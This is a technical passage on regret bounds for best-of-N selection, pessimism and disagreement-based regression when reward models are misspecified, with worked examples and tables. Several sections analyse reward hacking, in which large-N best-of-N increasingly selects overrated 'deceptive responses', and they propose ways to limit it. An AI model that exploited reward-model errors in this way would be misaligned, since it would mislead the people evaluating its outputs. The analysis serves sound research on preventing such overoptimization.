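The other tasks show the same pattern. The paper's tables contain 44 combinations of task, reference policy and reward model. Pessimism had the higher accuracy in 28, best-of-N in 15, and they tied in one. With the two smallest reward models, pessimism won 20 of 22 comparisons, but with the two largest it won only 8 of 22. Many of the differences are within statistical error. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because the tables report results for its best β but keep N at 8,192 for best-of-N. According to the paper, the two methods perform similarly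 when N is also well tuned.

Their theory predicts this similarity. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the best policy can spread its probability over the correct answers in proportion to the reference policy. The density ratio between the two policies is then the same for every correct answer, so the ratio's average and maximum are equal, and a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal. The experiments therefore test reward hacking at large N but not the gap between the cube root and the square root. A smaller trial on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, with another language model as the judge, was too noisy to separate the methods.

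Huang and colleagues also examined the distribution of scores for one GSM8K question, using responses from Gemma-2-2B. Under ARMO-RM, the highest-scoring incorrect response scored below the highest-scoring correct one. Best-of-N with a large enough N therefore always returns a correct answer to that question, however inaccurate the other scores are. Mean squared error does not capture this, because it penalizes underrating and overrating equally, whereas picking the highest-scoring response goes wrong mainly when responses are overrated. One question is little evidence of how often this happens, but Huang and colleagues conclude that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in some cases.

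### Ranking errors and win rates

Sriraman and Block object to both measures used in these results. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not the response that best-of-N selects. When the only supervision is comparisons between responses, the numerical reward is also partly an artefact of the model fitted to them. Sriraman and Block replace the squared error with a pairwise error, ε_pw, which is the average disagreement between the scores and the true rewards about which of two responses from the reference policy is better. A reversed pair counts as 1, and a pair that is tied under either the scores or the rewards, but not both, counts as ½. They measure performance by win rate, the probability that the chosen response is better than a fresh response from the reference policy, with ties counting as ½. Regret is then the comparator's win rate minus the learner's.

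Neither error bounds the other. If the scores rank every pair correctly, multiplying them all by a large constant keeps ε_pw at zero but makes the squared error large. When many responses are nearly equal in true reward, tiny random errors in their scores put many pairs in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero.

The regret of best-of-N under the new measures is at most a constant times

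N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E(M), with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

Here E(M) is the amount by which the comparator's probability of a response exceeds M times the reference probability, summed over all responses where it does. It is zero if no density ratio is above M. The first term again arises because best-of-N returns any given response at most N times as often as the reference policy does, so it raises the rate of ranking mistakes at most N-fold.

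Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound of order

min over M of M·ε_pw + E(M)

for every algorithm, in the sense that some pair of reward functions and some comparator force this much regret. A well-tuned best-of-N is therefore optimal up to a logarithm. The proof resembles the hidden-action argument. It finds a set of responses that has probability of at most ε_pw under the reference policy and that the algorithm also seldom returns. It then makes those responses truly better than their scores, and the comparator gives them M times as often as the reference policy does.

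Amplification therefore still occurs under the new measure. In the first example of this section, where one response in 400 is either much better or much worse than the rest, ε_pw is about 0.0025. Such a response has a win rate 0.5 above or below that of an ordinary one. The learner cannot tell which, so in one of the two versions it loses at least 0.25, about 100 times ε_pw.

The table compares the two settings when the average density ratio C is all we know about the comparator. It omits constants and logarithms.

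| Error and performance measure | Lower bound for every algorithm | Best-of-N with the best N |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, expected reward | √(C·ε²) | (C·ε²)^(1/3) |
| Pairwise error, win rate | √((C − 1)·ε_pw) | √((C − 1)·ε_pw) |

The gap closes partly because pairwise error does not depend on the size of a mistake. In the problem where best-of-N chose slightly overrated responses, with ε = 0.001 and N = 54, the model overrated one response in 54 by about 0.007. The squared error is tiny, but the model ranks those responses first when they belong last, which makes ε_pw about 3.6%. A reward model with a small pairwise error cannot have this flaw.

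Win rate also limits how much a rare, excellent response can count. If true rewards vary continuously, a response at the 95th percentile of the reference policy wins 95% of its comparisons with that policy's responses. A better response can raise the win rate by at most five percentage points, even if its reward is several times higher. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier lower bound relied on rare, high-reward responses, which barely affect the win rate.

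Reward hacking at large N remains. In the example with deceptive responses, the win rate of best-of-N falls from 94% at N = 79 to 2% at N = 10,000. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the N/M with the highest scores. Its regret is at most of order

E(M) + M·ε_pw + 1/N,

so for a fixed M the bound improves as N grows. With M = 20 and N = 10,000, the method picks at random from the top 500 responses in the example. About four of these are deceptive, and the win rate is about 97%. The developer still has to choose M, and with M = 2,500 nearly every response returned would be deceptive. The authors expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N is not a concern. They also prove that the chi-squared method can have a win-rate regret larger than their method's by any factor, with both tuned as well as possible.

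Many benchmarks measure win rate against a stronger model instead of the reference policy. If that model is at most L times as likely as the reference policy to give any particular response, the ranking-error term in the best-of-N bound grows by a factor of L. A response in the top 5% of the reference policy's responses may then not be good enough to beat the stronger model's.

The favourable result for best-of-N does not extend to expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove that small pairwise error and good coverage do not, in general, bound regret in expected reward. Under win rate, a disastrous response counts as one loss, the same as one that is only slightly worse than its alternative. A developer who needs to avoid rare disasters has to measure how bad a response is, and so cannot rely on best-of-N being optimal for win rate.

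## Regret proportional to ε when the data cover every policy

The √C lower bound for reward models assumes only that their errors are small on average. A learner can do better if some function in the reward class is within ε of the truth at every action and the data contain every action that a policy might take. Least squares can still fail under these conditions, because a candidate function can offset a large error on rare data with a slightly better fit everywhere else. Amortila and colleagues' paper on misspecified regression proposes disagreement-based regression, which prevents this tradeoff.

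### Counting only clear disagreements

The method compares candidates in pairs. For two functions f and g in the reward class and observed rewards yᵢ at actions aᵢ, let

L(f, g) = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · [(f(aᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(aᵢ) − yᵢ)²].

The filter wᵢ is 1 if f(aᵢ) and g(aᵢ) differ by at least a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. L(f, g) is positive when g fits better than f on the points where they clearly disagree. The method returns the function f with the smallest value of

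max over g of L(f, g),

so it judges each candidate by its worst result against any rival.

In the earlier bandit example, a common action made up 99% of the data and had reward 0.90, and a rare action had reward 0.50. One candidate predicted 0.95 and 0.55, the other predicted 0.90 and 0.99, and ε was 0.05. With τ = 3ε = 0.15, the filter drops the common action, where the predictions differ by only 0.05, and keeps the rare one, where they differ by 0.44. On the rare action, the squared error is 0.0025 for the first candidate and 0.2401 for the second. With unlimited data, the second candidate's worst result is therefore 0.01 × 0.2376, or about 0.0024, while the first candidate's is 0, from the comparison with itself. The method returns the first candidate, which correctly ranks the common action higher. Least squares chose the second candidate, which led to the rare action and a regret of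 0.40.

The general argument is almost as short. Let h be the best approximant, and suppose that f differs from h by at least τ at action a, where τ is at least 2ε. Since h is within ε of the true reward r(a), f is off by at least τ − ε. Hence

(f(a) − r(a))² − (h(a) − r(a))² ≥ (τ − ε)² − ε² = τ² − 2τε ≥ 0.

The left side is the expected value of the bracket in L(f, h), because subtracting two squared losses for the same observation cancels the variance of the noise. Every point that passes the filter therefore counts in favour of h, and with unlimited data no other candidate does better than h.

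The function f that the method returns must do at least as well as h, so no rival beats f either. In particular, h does not, so L(f, h) ≤ 0. But L(f, h) is at least τ² − 2τε times the share of the data on which f and h differ by τ or more. With τ = 3ε, the multiplier is 3ε² > 0, so this share must be zero. Therefore f is within 3ε of h, and within 4ε of the truth, at every action in the data. If these are all the available actions, choosing the action that maximizes f gives regret of at most 8ε, however rare the best action is in the data.

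The argument would fail with a threshold below 2ε. Suppose the true reward is 0 and h predicts ε. A candidate that predicts −ε/2 differs from h by 1.5ε and fits better. If such points counted, a candidate's small advantages at many of them could again offset a large error elsewhere.

### Finite data and an unknown ε

With n observations and N functions in the class, the returned function can still be wrong by more than 4ε on some of the data. With probability 1 − δ, the share of the data distribution on which this happens is at most about

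3.6 · log(2N/δ) / (n·ε²).

Least squares has no guarantee of this kind under misspecification, since a mean squared error of ε² permits an error of 10ε on 1% of the data. (The constant holds for rewards and predictions between 0 and 1. The paper allows values from −1 to 1, for which the variance step in its proof needs larger constants.)

For a policy with density-ratio coverage C, the expected squared error is at most 17ε² plus an estimation term of order

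C · log(N/δ) / n.

Errors below 4ε contribute up to 16ε², and handling the larger ones adds another ε², for a total of 17ε². The estimation term still depends on coverage because as few as n/C of the observations may concern the actions the policy takes. Amortila and colleagues note that this term is optimal at this level of generality. Least squares has the same estimation term, but its squared error can approach C·ε² even with unlimited data. For C = 100 and ε = 0.05, C·ε² is 0.25, while 17ε² is 0.0425. When C is below 17, the new guarantee is no better than the worst case for least squares. Lowering the threshold from 4ε to 2ε reduces the constant from 17 to 10, but the estimation term in the proof then shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. The best possible constant is unknown.

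The learner does not need to know ε, whereas the pessimistic rules for fixed datasets had to be given it. The learner can run the method with thresholds 1, ½, ¼ and so on, down to the level of the estimation error, and at each threshold keep every function that no rival clearly beats. It then finds the smallest threshold for which some function is kept at that threshold and all larger ones, and returns such a function. The best approximant h is kept at every threshold from 3ε upwards, so the search always reaches the smallest threshold on the list above 3ε, which is less than 6ε. The returned function was also kept at that threshold, which puts it within 7ε of the truth on the data in the limit.

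### Several decision steps

For sequential problems, Amortila and colleagues add the filter to an existing offline method. For each candidate value function f, that method labels every recorded transition with the reward plus γ times the largest value that f gives in the next state. It then checks whether another function in the class predicts these labels better than f does. The optimal value function passes the check because it equals its own Bellman backup.

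The theorem requires some function in the class to be within ε of its own backup, and the backup of every function in the class to be within ε of another function in the class. The constant C must bound the density ratio, over states and actions, of every policy that maximizes a function in the class. (The proof also uses coverage of the optimal policy, which need not be one of these when the class is misspecified.) The guarantees with and without the filter are then, up to constants:

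| Method | Misspecification term | Estimation term |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ε√C/(1−γ) | √(C·log(N/δ)/n)/(1−γ) |
| With the filter | ε/(1−γ) | √(C·log(N/δ)/n)/(1−γ) |

For γ = 0.9, C = 400 and ε = 0.001, the misspecification term is 0.2 with the factor √C and 0.01 without it. A learner could already avoid this factor by estimating the rewards and transitions of every state separately, but the number of samples needed then grows with the number of states. With the filtered method, it grows only with log N.

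An online learner collects its own data, so the relevant condition is that good coverage is possible. Coverability is the smallest C for which some distribution at each step gives every policy in the class a density ratio of at most C. The learner does not have to know this distribution. Amortila and colleagues add the filter to GOLF, an algorithm that keeps all value functions consistent with its data and follows the most optimistic one. Over T episodes of H steps, with total reward of at most 1 per episode, the regret is of order

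εHT + H·√(C·T·log(THN/δ)·log T).

The loss from misspecification is thus about εH per episode, with no factor for coverage or dimension. In a contextual bandit with K actions and contexts drawn from a fixed distribution, C is at most K, as choosing actions uniformly shows. The loss per round is then of order ε, compared with ε√K in SquareCB's guarantee.

This is consistent with the √d lower bound because, in the hidden-action problem, C equals the number of actions k, which can be exponential in d. The estimation term then exceeds any possible loss until the learner has had time to try a large share of the actions.

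### Where the guarantee stops

The example with 100 recorded and 100 unseen actions shows why feature coverage is not enough. The 100 linear functions that fit the possible positions of the hidden reward all predict 0.05 or −0.05 on the recorded actions, so any two differ there by at most 0.1. With ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.15, the filter discards the entire dataset. The method may then return any of the 100 functions, and no other method could do better.

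Amortila and colleagues therefore find that whether a loss of order √C·ε can be avoided depends on which of the two kinds of coverage the data have. If the data cover all relevant policies only in feature space, the loss is unavoidable in general. If the density ratios are bounded, it can be avoided with a number of samples polynomial in C and log N.

The bound on the worst-case error is also necessary. The proof requires h to be within ε of the truth at every point that passes the filter, and a function with a small root-mean-square error can be badly wrong at those points. The website example in the section on fixed datasets showed that if only the root-mean-square error is small, no method can avoid a loss of order √C·ε, even when the density ratio is at most C for every policy.

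The data must cover every policy because the learner might select any of them. For a single decision, pessimism reduces this requirement to covering the comparator, by a short calculation that is not in the paper. With unlimited data and τ = 3ε, the learner keeps every function that no rival beats and chooses the policy whose lowest predicted reward under these functions is highest. Since h is among them, the chosen policy's true reward is at most ε below its lowest prediction. For a comparator with a finite density ratio, the lowest prediction is at most 4ε below its true reward, because all the kept functions are within 3ε of h on the data. The regret is therefore at most 5ε, compared with ε(1 + √(2C)) for the pessimistic rule based on least squares. Setting τ requires an upper bound on ε, because a threshold below 3ε might eliminate h.

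### The cost of the search

All of this assumes unlimited computation. With 100 weights that can each take ten values, the class has N = 10^100 functions. The estimation term contains only log N, which is about 230, but a direct search has to consider 10^200 pairs. The filter also makes the objective discontinuous and non-convex, so standard optimization methods are not guaranteed to find the minimum. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear tractable, and leave an efficient alternative and an extension to infinite classes for future work.

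No efficient version appears to have been published by October 2026. Steier lists tractable algorithms for offline reinforcement learning under misspecification among the open problems. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Blasiok, 2026) gives efficient methods for estimating the average of a function under a distribution that differs from the data's, but a learner that maximizes its estimates needs more than one average.

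A related problem suggests that the obstacle could be fundamental. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study a learner that sees example sequences of H tokens but whose model class does not contain the true distribution. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the true and learned distributions over whole sequences. The error of next-token prediction, or of any other method that sums a loss over tokens, can be at least of order H times that of the best model in the class. A min-max estimator, which also tests candidates against rivals, reduces the factor to a constant. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm achieves a constant factor for a class of models that are linear in fixed features. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an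 efficient algorithm can divide the factor of H by any chosen constant. It is unknown whether disagreement-based regression faces a similar barrier.

### A guarantee for preferences

Recent papers on preferences and on misspecification come close to this setting but do not cover it. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) limits the total deviation of preference probabilities from an ideal over all episodes. With a constant error, this total grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* that the learner observes rewards, and they name preference feedback as a direction for future work. The following guarantee is derived here, not taken from a published theorem.

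Suppose each record contains a prompt, two responses a and b drawn independently from the reference policy, and a label showing which one a person preferred. Suppose also that the Bradley–Terry model holds, all rewards and candidate functions lie between 0 and R, and one of the N candidates is within ε of the true reward for every response. A candidate f predicts that a wins with probability σ(f(a) − f(b)).

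1. As shown earlier, the best approximant's predicted probabilities are off by at most ε/2.
2. We apply disagreement-based regression to the labels with τ = 3 × ε/2. With unlimited data, the fitted probabilities are within 4 × ε/2 = 2ε of the truth on every pair in the data.
3. Let κ be the slope of the logistic function at a difference of R, which is its smallest slope between −R and R. The true and fitted reward differences both lie in this range, so they are within 2ε/κ of each other.
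4. Let b be the best response to a prompt and c the one with the highest fitted reward. The fitted difference between b and c is at most 0, so the true difference, which is the regret, is at most 2ε/κ.

The last step uses the pair of b and c, so the data must cover pairs of responses. Let C₂ be the density-ratio coverage of the pairs made up of a comparator's response and the learner's. Adding the estimation error from the proof of Amortila and colleagues gives

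regret ≤ (1/κ) · (2ε + √(160·C₂·log(2N/δ)/n)).

If each policy has a density ratio of up to C, the ratio for pairs, C₂, can be as large as C². We can avoid the square by comparing each policy's response with a third response from the reference policy. This doubles the whole bound but replaces C₂ with C. When C = 400 and C₂ = C², the estimation term becomes ten times smaller.

With R = 5, C = 400 and log(2N/δ) = 20, it still takes more than ten trillion comparisons to bring the estimation term in this version of the bound below 0.1. The estimation term in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) depends on similar quantities, including 1/√n, a measure of policy coverage and the exponential factor e^(2R).

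The factor 1/κ in the limiting regret comes from filtering on probabilities. With ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.15. If one response is truly better by 5, a candidate that estimates the difference as 2 predicts a preference of 88% instead of 99.3%. This gap is too small for the filter to reject the candidate, even though its estimate is wrong by 3, which is 30ε.

A different filter removes the slope factor from the limiting regret. It keeps a pair only if the two candidates' reward differences are at least 6ε apart. The loss is still the squared error of the predicted probabilities. On such a pair, the best approximant's reward difference is off by at most 2ε and the rival's by at least 4ε. The logistic function's slope changes by at most a factor of e^u over a distance u. Relative to the slope at the true difference, the best approximant's error in probability is therefore at most e^(2ε) −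 1, and the rival's is at least 1 − e^(−4ε). At ε = 0.1 these bounds are 0.22 and 0.33, and their ratio grows as ε shrinks. The best approximant therefore has the smaller error on every pair that passes the filter, as before. The fitted reward differences are within 8ε of the truth on the data, and for ε up to 0.1 the limiting regret is at most 8ε, with no slope or coverage factor. The inverse slope remains in the estimation term.

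### Density ratios of whole responses

For language models, the coverage condition applies to whole responses. Rohatgi and colleagues write the probability of a response as the product of its tokens' probabilities, so density ratios multiply along the response. If an optimized policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the ratio for the response is about 14,000. If a policy always gives the same 100-token response, and the reference policy gives each of those tokens a probability of ½, the ratio is about 10^30. The theorem still holds for such a policy, but no dataset is large enough to make the estimation term small.

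Restricting the policies keeps the ratio finite. For best-of-N, C is at most N for any reward function. A Kullback–Leibler penalty also limits the ratio. In the notation of Hong and colleagues, the penalized policy reweights the reference policy in proportion to exp(η·f(y)), where f is a reward function and a larger η means a weaker penalty. If f lies between 0 and 1, the density ratio is at most e^η. This bound is about 150 for η = 5, 22,000 for η = 10, and 485 million for η = 20.

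Under either restriction, the data from the reference policy cover every policy the learner might choose, but the worst-case error can still be large. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some positive probability, so keeping this error small requires a reward class containing a function that is accurate even for very strange responses. In the example with deceptive responses, the reward model's root-mean-square error was only 0.02, but its worst-case error was 1, which makes a guarantee of 8ε vacuous.

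## Conditions on features and reward gaps that remove the dimension factor

The guarantee of order ε in the previous section required data on every action a policy might take. When there are too many actions for that, a learner can still avoid a loss of √d·ε if some assumption rules out the hidden-action problem. Such assumptions restrict either the features, which the learner can inspect, or the rewards, which it cannot.

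### How much a few queries reveal about the rest

Lattimore and colleagues define a factor that depends on the features and on the number of queries q:

λ_q = min over sets C of q actions, max over v, of (largest |v·φ(a)| over all actions) / (largest |v·φ(a)| over C).

The factor is large if, whichever q actions the learner queries, some linear function is small on all of them and much larger elsewhere. Proposition 4.6 of Lattimore and colleagues states that q noise-free queries are enough to estimate every reward to within just over ε(1 + 2λ_q), and that no learner can guarantee better than ε(1 + λ_q). For the lower bound, suppose every query returns 0. Some linear function stays within ε of zero on the queried actions but reaches ελ_q at another action. The reward there could be ε(1 + λ_q) or the negative of that, and the learner cannot tell which. (This argument needs λ_q to be above 1.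 With two actions, features 1 and 0.5, and one query, λ_q is exactly 1, yet the learner can achieve an accuracy of 1.5ε.)

A short calculation, not in the paper, closes the gap between the two bounds. For an unqueried action b, the learner writes φ(b) as a weighted sum of the queried feature vectors and predicts b's reward with the same weighted sum of the observed rewards. Every reward is within ε of a linear function of the features, so the prediction is off by at most ε times one plus the total absolute weight. By linear-programming duality, if the learner has queried the best set C, it can keep that total at or below λ_q. The error is then at most ε(1 + λ_q), which matches the lower bound, and choosing the action with the highest estimate gives regret of at most 2ε(1 + λ_q). Lattimore and colleagues have no matching lower bound for a learner that only needs to find a good action.

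In the hidden-action problem, λ_q stays large until the learner has queried every action. If action i is unqueried, using φ(i) as the weights gives a prediction of 1 for that action and at most η, the largest inner product, for all the others, so λ_q is at least 1/η for every q below k. With a million actions and 11,053 features, λ_q is at least 10 even after 999,999 queries.

Smooth features behave very differently because they limit how narrow a peak can be. Suppose an action is a time of day for sending a message, measured as an angle so that a full day is 2π. The features are a constant, plus a sine and a cosine for each whole number of cycles per day up to J, so d = 2J + 1. If a linear combination of these features reaches its largest absolute value M at some time, then an inequality due to Marcel Riesz shows that its absolute value at an angle x from that time is still at least M·cos(Jx),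 as long as Jx is at most π/2.

With J = 500 and 1,001 features, the function therefore stays above 0.7M for at least 43 seconds around its peak. If the learner queries 2,000 evenly spaced times, 43 seconds apart, at least one query falls within that interval. So λ_q is at most √2, and the regret is at most 4.9ε. Doubling J requires twice as many queries but leaves this regret bound unchanged. The general guarantee from experimental design is already about 91ε with 1,001 features.

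### The Lebesgue constant of a least-squares fit

Learners more often use least squares, for which a similar factor applies. The √d in the earlier guarantee came from replacing the average of |c(a)| with its root mean square, where c(a) is the influence of the reward at a on a prediction. The largest value of that average over all predictions is the Lebesgue constant, which in approximation theory measures how much a fitting procedure can magnify a worst-case error. *Beyond Least Squares* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2025) shows that this constant governs the amplification in least-squares regression and that it depends on both the features and the data distribution.

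For the time-of-day features with data spread evenly over the day, the root mean square of the influences is exactly √d. But the influence falls off roughly in inverse proportion to distance in time, so its average absolute value grows only like (4/π²)·log d + 0.99. The table gives the resulting limits on regret with unlimited data.

| Features | √d | Lebesgue constant | Regret limit using √d | Regret limit using the constant |
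|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10.0 | 2.86 | 22ε | 7.7ε |
| 1,001 | 31.6 | 3.79 | 65ε | 9.6ε |
| 10,001 | 100.0 | 4.72 | 202ε | 11.4ε |

These numbers depend on even coverage. Suppose the data come only from one half of the day. With just 11 features, some function in the class stays between −1 and 1 throughout that half and reaches 3,363 in the middle of the other. By the lower-bound argument above, no method can guarantee an estimate there accurate to within 3,364ε. Smooth features therefore remove the dimension factor only when the data are spread out enough.

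In their 2026 paper on kernelized bandits, Maran and Szepesvári extend the analysis to kernel ridge regression, which in effect uses infinitely many features and shrinks each one. If feature i has eigenvalue μᵢ and the regularization level is τ, the fit keeps a fraction μᵢ/(τ + μᵢ) of that feature's contribution. The sum of these fractions is the effective dimension. When no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, the Lebesgue constant is at most the square root of the effective dimension, the kernel version of √d.

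The improvement comes from treating the fit as a combination of truncated Fourier sums like the ones above. If the eigenvalues fall steadily with frequency, the fractions do too, and the combination is close to a weighted average. Each truncated sum has a logarithmic Lebesgue constant, so the combination's Lebesgue constant is of order log(κ/τ), where κ bounds the kernel.

One standard case does even better than the theorem. In the periodic Matérn kernel with smoothness ½, μᵢ is proportional to 1/(1 + i²). The influences are then all positive, and the Lebesgue constant is below 1 at every τ. If μᵢ equals 1/(1 + i²) and τ is one millionth, the effective dimension is about 3,100 and the generic bound is 56. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

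With m input variables, a product of such kernels gives a bound of order log^(2m−1)(κᵐ/τ), which is polylogarithmic but can still be large. For two variables with κ = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is 13.8 and the bound is about 2,600, ignoring constants. The generic bound for the same kernel is at most √(κ/τ) = 1,000, so the polylogarithmic bound helps only at much smaller τ.

The result also requires features close to a Fourier basis. Matérn and squared-exponential kernels on a bounded region depend only on the distance between inputs, but that is not enough to meet this requirement. Maran and Szepesvári suggest replacing such a kernel with a periodic version, which differs little if the period is long compared with the region. For online learners, they reduce the misspecification term in cumulative regret from √γₙ·nε to nε, up to logarithmic factors, where γₙ is the most information that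 n observations can provide about the function. Their algorithm fits small regions separately, so an error in one region cannot spread to the others. The theorem requires an assumption about how fast the eigenvalues fall within each region.

### When only a few features matter

Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, instead assume that the best linear approximation to the reward gives non-zero weight to only s of the d features, though the learner does not know which ones. They also assume that rewards are noise-free and that feature and weight vectors have length at most 1.

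Their algorithm lists every set of s features together with a fine grid of possible weights. When two candidates differ by more than 2.5ε at some action, they cannot both be accurate there, so the learner queries that action and discards a candidate that is wrong. In the end, every surviving candidate is within 4ε of every reward, which limits regret to 8ε. Each query removes at least one candidate, so the number of queries is at most of order

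(1/ε)^s · (number of sets of s features),

or roughly (d/ε)^s. (The printed algorithm compares only candidates that use different sets of features. The proof needs comparisons within each set too, and adding them leaves the bound on the number of queries unchanged.)

With d = 1,000, s = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is up to 840 million queries. A second algorithm by Dong and Yang replaces the grid with an experimental design for each set of features. It needs about 7.5 million queries for a regret of at most 18ε, compared with 7,750 queries for about 91ε without sparsity. With a million actions, querying them all would take fewer queries, so the two algorithms are useful only when the number of actions is far larger.

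Sparsity excludes the original hidden-action problem because its weights, φ(i), are a random vector with d non-zero entries. But a smaller version is still possible with sparse weights. Suppose each action has 100 non-zero features out of 10,000, each equal to 0.1. Two actions that share t of these features have inner product t/100, and two random choices share only one feature on average, so one can choose 10,000 such actions with no two sharing more than ten. If action i has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, the weights φ(i) have only 100 non-zero entries and fit all rewards to within 0.1. The learner still needs about 5,000 queries on average to find action i, and until then its regret is 10ε.

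Dong and Yang prove a general bound of this kind. When d is large enough compared with s, a learner that tolerates regret Δ needs a number of queries exponential in s·ε/Δ. This number is exponential in s when Δ is a fixed multiple of ε, and exponential in √s when Δ is √s·ε.

Their paper also makes a claim that cannot hold in general. It proposes compressing the features to p = log(k)/v² dimensions, which changes each prediction by up to 2v, and claims that about √(log k)/ε queries then give an accuracy of order (log k)^(1/4)·√ε regardless of d and s. If this were true, a hidden action could be found with far fewer than k/2 queries when ε is small and k is large. The proof sketch omits the 2v that compression adds to the misspecification error. The design multiplies this 2v by √p, and the product is of order √(log k) for every choice of v.

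### A gap between the best action and the others

Suppose the best action has a reward at least Δ higher than every other action. Any action with regret below Δ must then be the best one. For a fixed set of actions, regret is guaranteed to be at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)), so it must be zero whenever Δ is larger than this bound. With d = 100 features, Δ has to exceed about 30ε.

*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* proves a similar result for action sets that change from round to round. Its algorithm, a version of LinUCB, adds an observation to the regression only if the chosen action's uncertainty (the exploration bonus without its factor β) is at least a threshold Γ. This can happen at most about d/Γ² times. With N stored observations, misspecification shifts a prediction by at most ε·√N times the action's uncertainty. Once the uncertainty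 falls below Γ, the shift is therefore at most of order ε·√(d/Γ²)·Γ = ε√d. If this is well below Δ, the learner picks the best action.

Under this condition, cumulative regret is of order d²/Δ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of rounds. The algorithm requires Δ as an input, but the same paper shows that an older method, SupLinUCB, achieves the same rate without it.

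The hidden-action problem fails the condition because its gap is the hidden reward, which is smaller than ε√d by a factor of about √(8 log k). The condition and the earlier lower bound together put the boundary of efficient learning near ε = Δ/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem's constants make its actual requirement much stricter. For d = 100, Δ = 0.1, noise of size 1 and a failure probability of 1%, Δ/√d is 0.01, but the theorem requires ε to be below about 0.000012.

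### Errors that shrink near the best action

An error at a clearly inferior action matters little as long as the action still looks inferior. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) builds this into the definition of misspecification. It requires some linear function f to satisfy, at every action a,

|f(a) − r(a)| ≤ ρ · (best reward − r(a)), with ρ < 1.

The right side is zero at the best action, so f must be exactly correct there. At every other action, f stays below the best reward, so maximizing f selects the best action.

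The paper proves that ordinary LinUCB, with no extra bonus, then has cumulative regret of order √n over n rounds, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d. The misspecification error in each round is at most ρ times that round's regret, so subtracting it from the regret and dividing by 1 − ρ leaves no term proportional to n.

The limit on ρ still depends on the dimension. LinUCB's guarantee requires ρ to be below order 1/(d√(log n)), while a version of phased elimination needs only ρ ≤ 1/(16√d). With 100 features, the guarantee for phased elimination allows a prediction error of up to about 0.003 for an action that is 0.5 worse than the best. For LinUCB over a million rounds, with all vector lengths and the noise bounded by 1, the limit on this error is about 0.0002.

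The hidden-action problem shows that a limit of this kind is necessary, although the paper does not make the connection. Suppose the hidden action i has reward δ, so that every other action is δ worse. The weights δφ(i) predict the reward exactly at the hidden action and with an error of at most ηδ at the others, so the problem satisfies the new definition with ρ = η. Since suitable features exist once η reaches √(8 log(k)/d), no algorithm can handle a ρ of that size without searching through the actions. For a million actions, that ρ is 168 times the limit for phased elimination, and what happens between the two values remains open.

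### Large errors that leave the choice unchanged

Some problems cause a learner no difficulty even though ε is far larger than the gap. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two actions whose single features are 3 and 1 and whose rewards are 20 and 18. The best weight is 9.5, which predicts rewards of 28.5 and 9.5, so ε is 8.5 while the gap is only 2. However a learner divides its noise-free observations between the actions, least squares returns a weight between 20/3 and 18. Any positive weight ranks the first action higher, so the learner always chooses correctly.

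The robust observation region is the set of reward vectors for which the least-squares fit ranks the truly best action first under every distribution of the data. A reward vector is in this region if and only if, for every set of d actions with linearly independent features, the weights that fit those d rewards exactly also rank the best action first. This condition is sufficient because every weighted least-squares fit is an average of these exact solutions, and an average of weight vectors that all rank the same action first also ranks it first.

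Banerjee and Gopalan prove cumulative regret of order √n for LinUCB and ε-greedy on problems inside the region and away from its boundary. These bounds do not depend on the size of the misspecification error. In round t, their ε-greedy explores at random with probability 1/√t and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. (The ε in its name is unrelated to misspecification.) Banerjee and Gopalan extend the result to contextual bandits with finitely many contexts if the fit ranks the best action first in every context.

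The hidden-action problem fails the test because d worthless actions with independent features force the weights to be zero, so every action ties. A small ε does not guarantee robustness, since the earlier example with features 0.1, 1 and −1 also fails even though ε is at most 0.1.

In the version published at AISTATS in 2026, Banerjee and Gopalan suggest that these conditions explain why approximate value-based methods often work in practice. Testing this explanation on a particular problem requires the true rewards, and the number of sets to check grows quickly, reaching about 10⁶⁹ for 500 actions and 50 features.

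### Applying the conditions to reward models for language

A reward model typically computes its score as a linear function of its last layer's activations, so if that layer is fixed, those activations are the features φ. A developer can inspect these features for any response, but has only human comparisons as evidence about the true reward.

| Condition | What it depends on | What the developer can establish from data |
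|---|---|---|
| Small λ_q or Lebesgue constant | Features and coverage | Its value over sampled responses |
| Few relevant features | Best approximant to the true reward | Whether a sparse model predicts held-out comparisons well on average |
| Large gap | Rewards of the best and second-best responses | The gap within a short list of candidates |
| Gap-adjusted error | Best reward, and the error at every response | Whether a particular reward model violates it |
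| Robust region | Rewards of all responses | Whether the top choice changes with the training data |

Only the feature condition can be checked without knowing the true reward. For each new response, a linear program finds the smallest total absolute weight needed to write its features as a linear combination of the training responses' features. With preference data, the program uses differences between the features of compared responses. A large total means that small errors on the training responses could become large errors on the new one. A small total limits this amplification, but ε remains unknown. The largest total in a sample may understate the risk, because an optimized policy can produce responses unlike any in the sample.

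Sparsity is harder to verify. If a model with 20 active features predicts held-out comparisons as well as one with 4,000, its average error is no worse, but Dong and Yang's theorem requires a small error at every response. The learner also has to choose its own queries, and it needs prohibitively many, since there are already about 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 features from 4,000.

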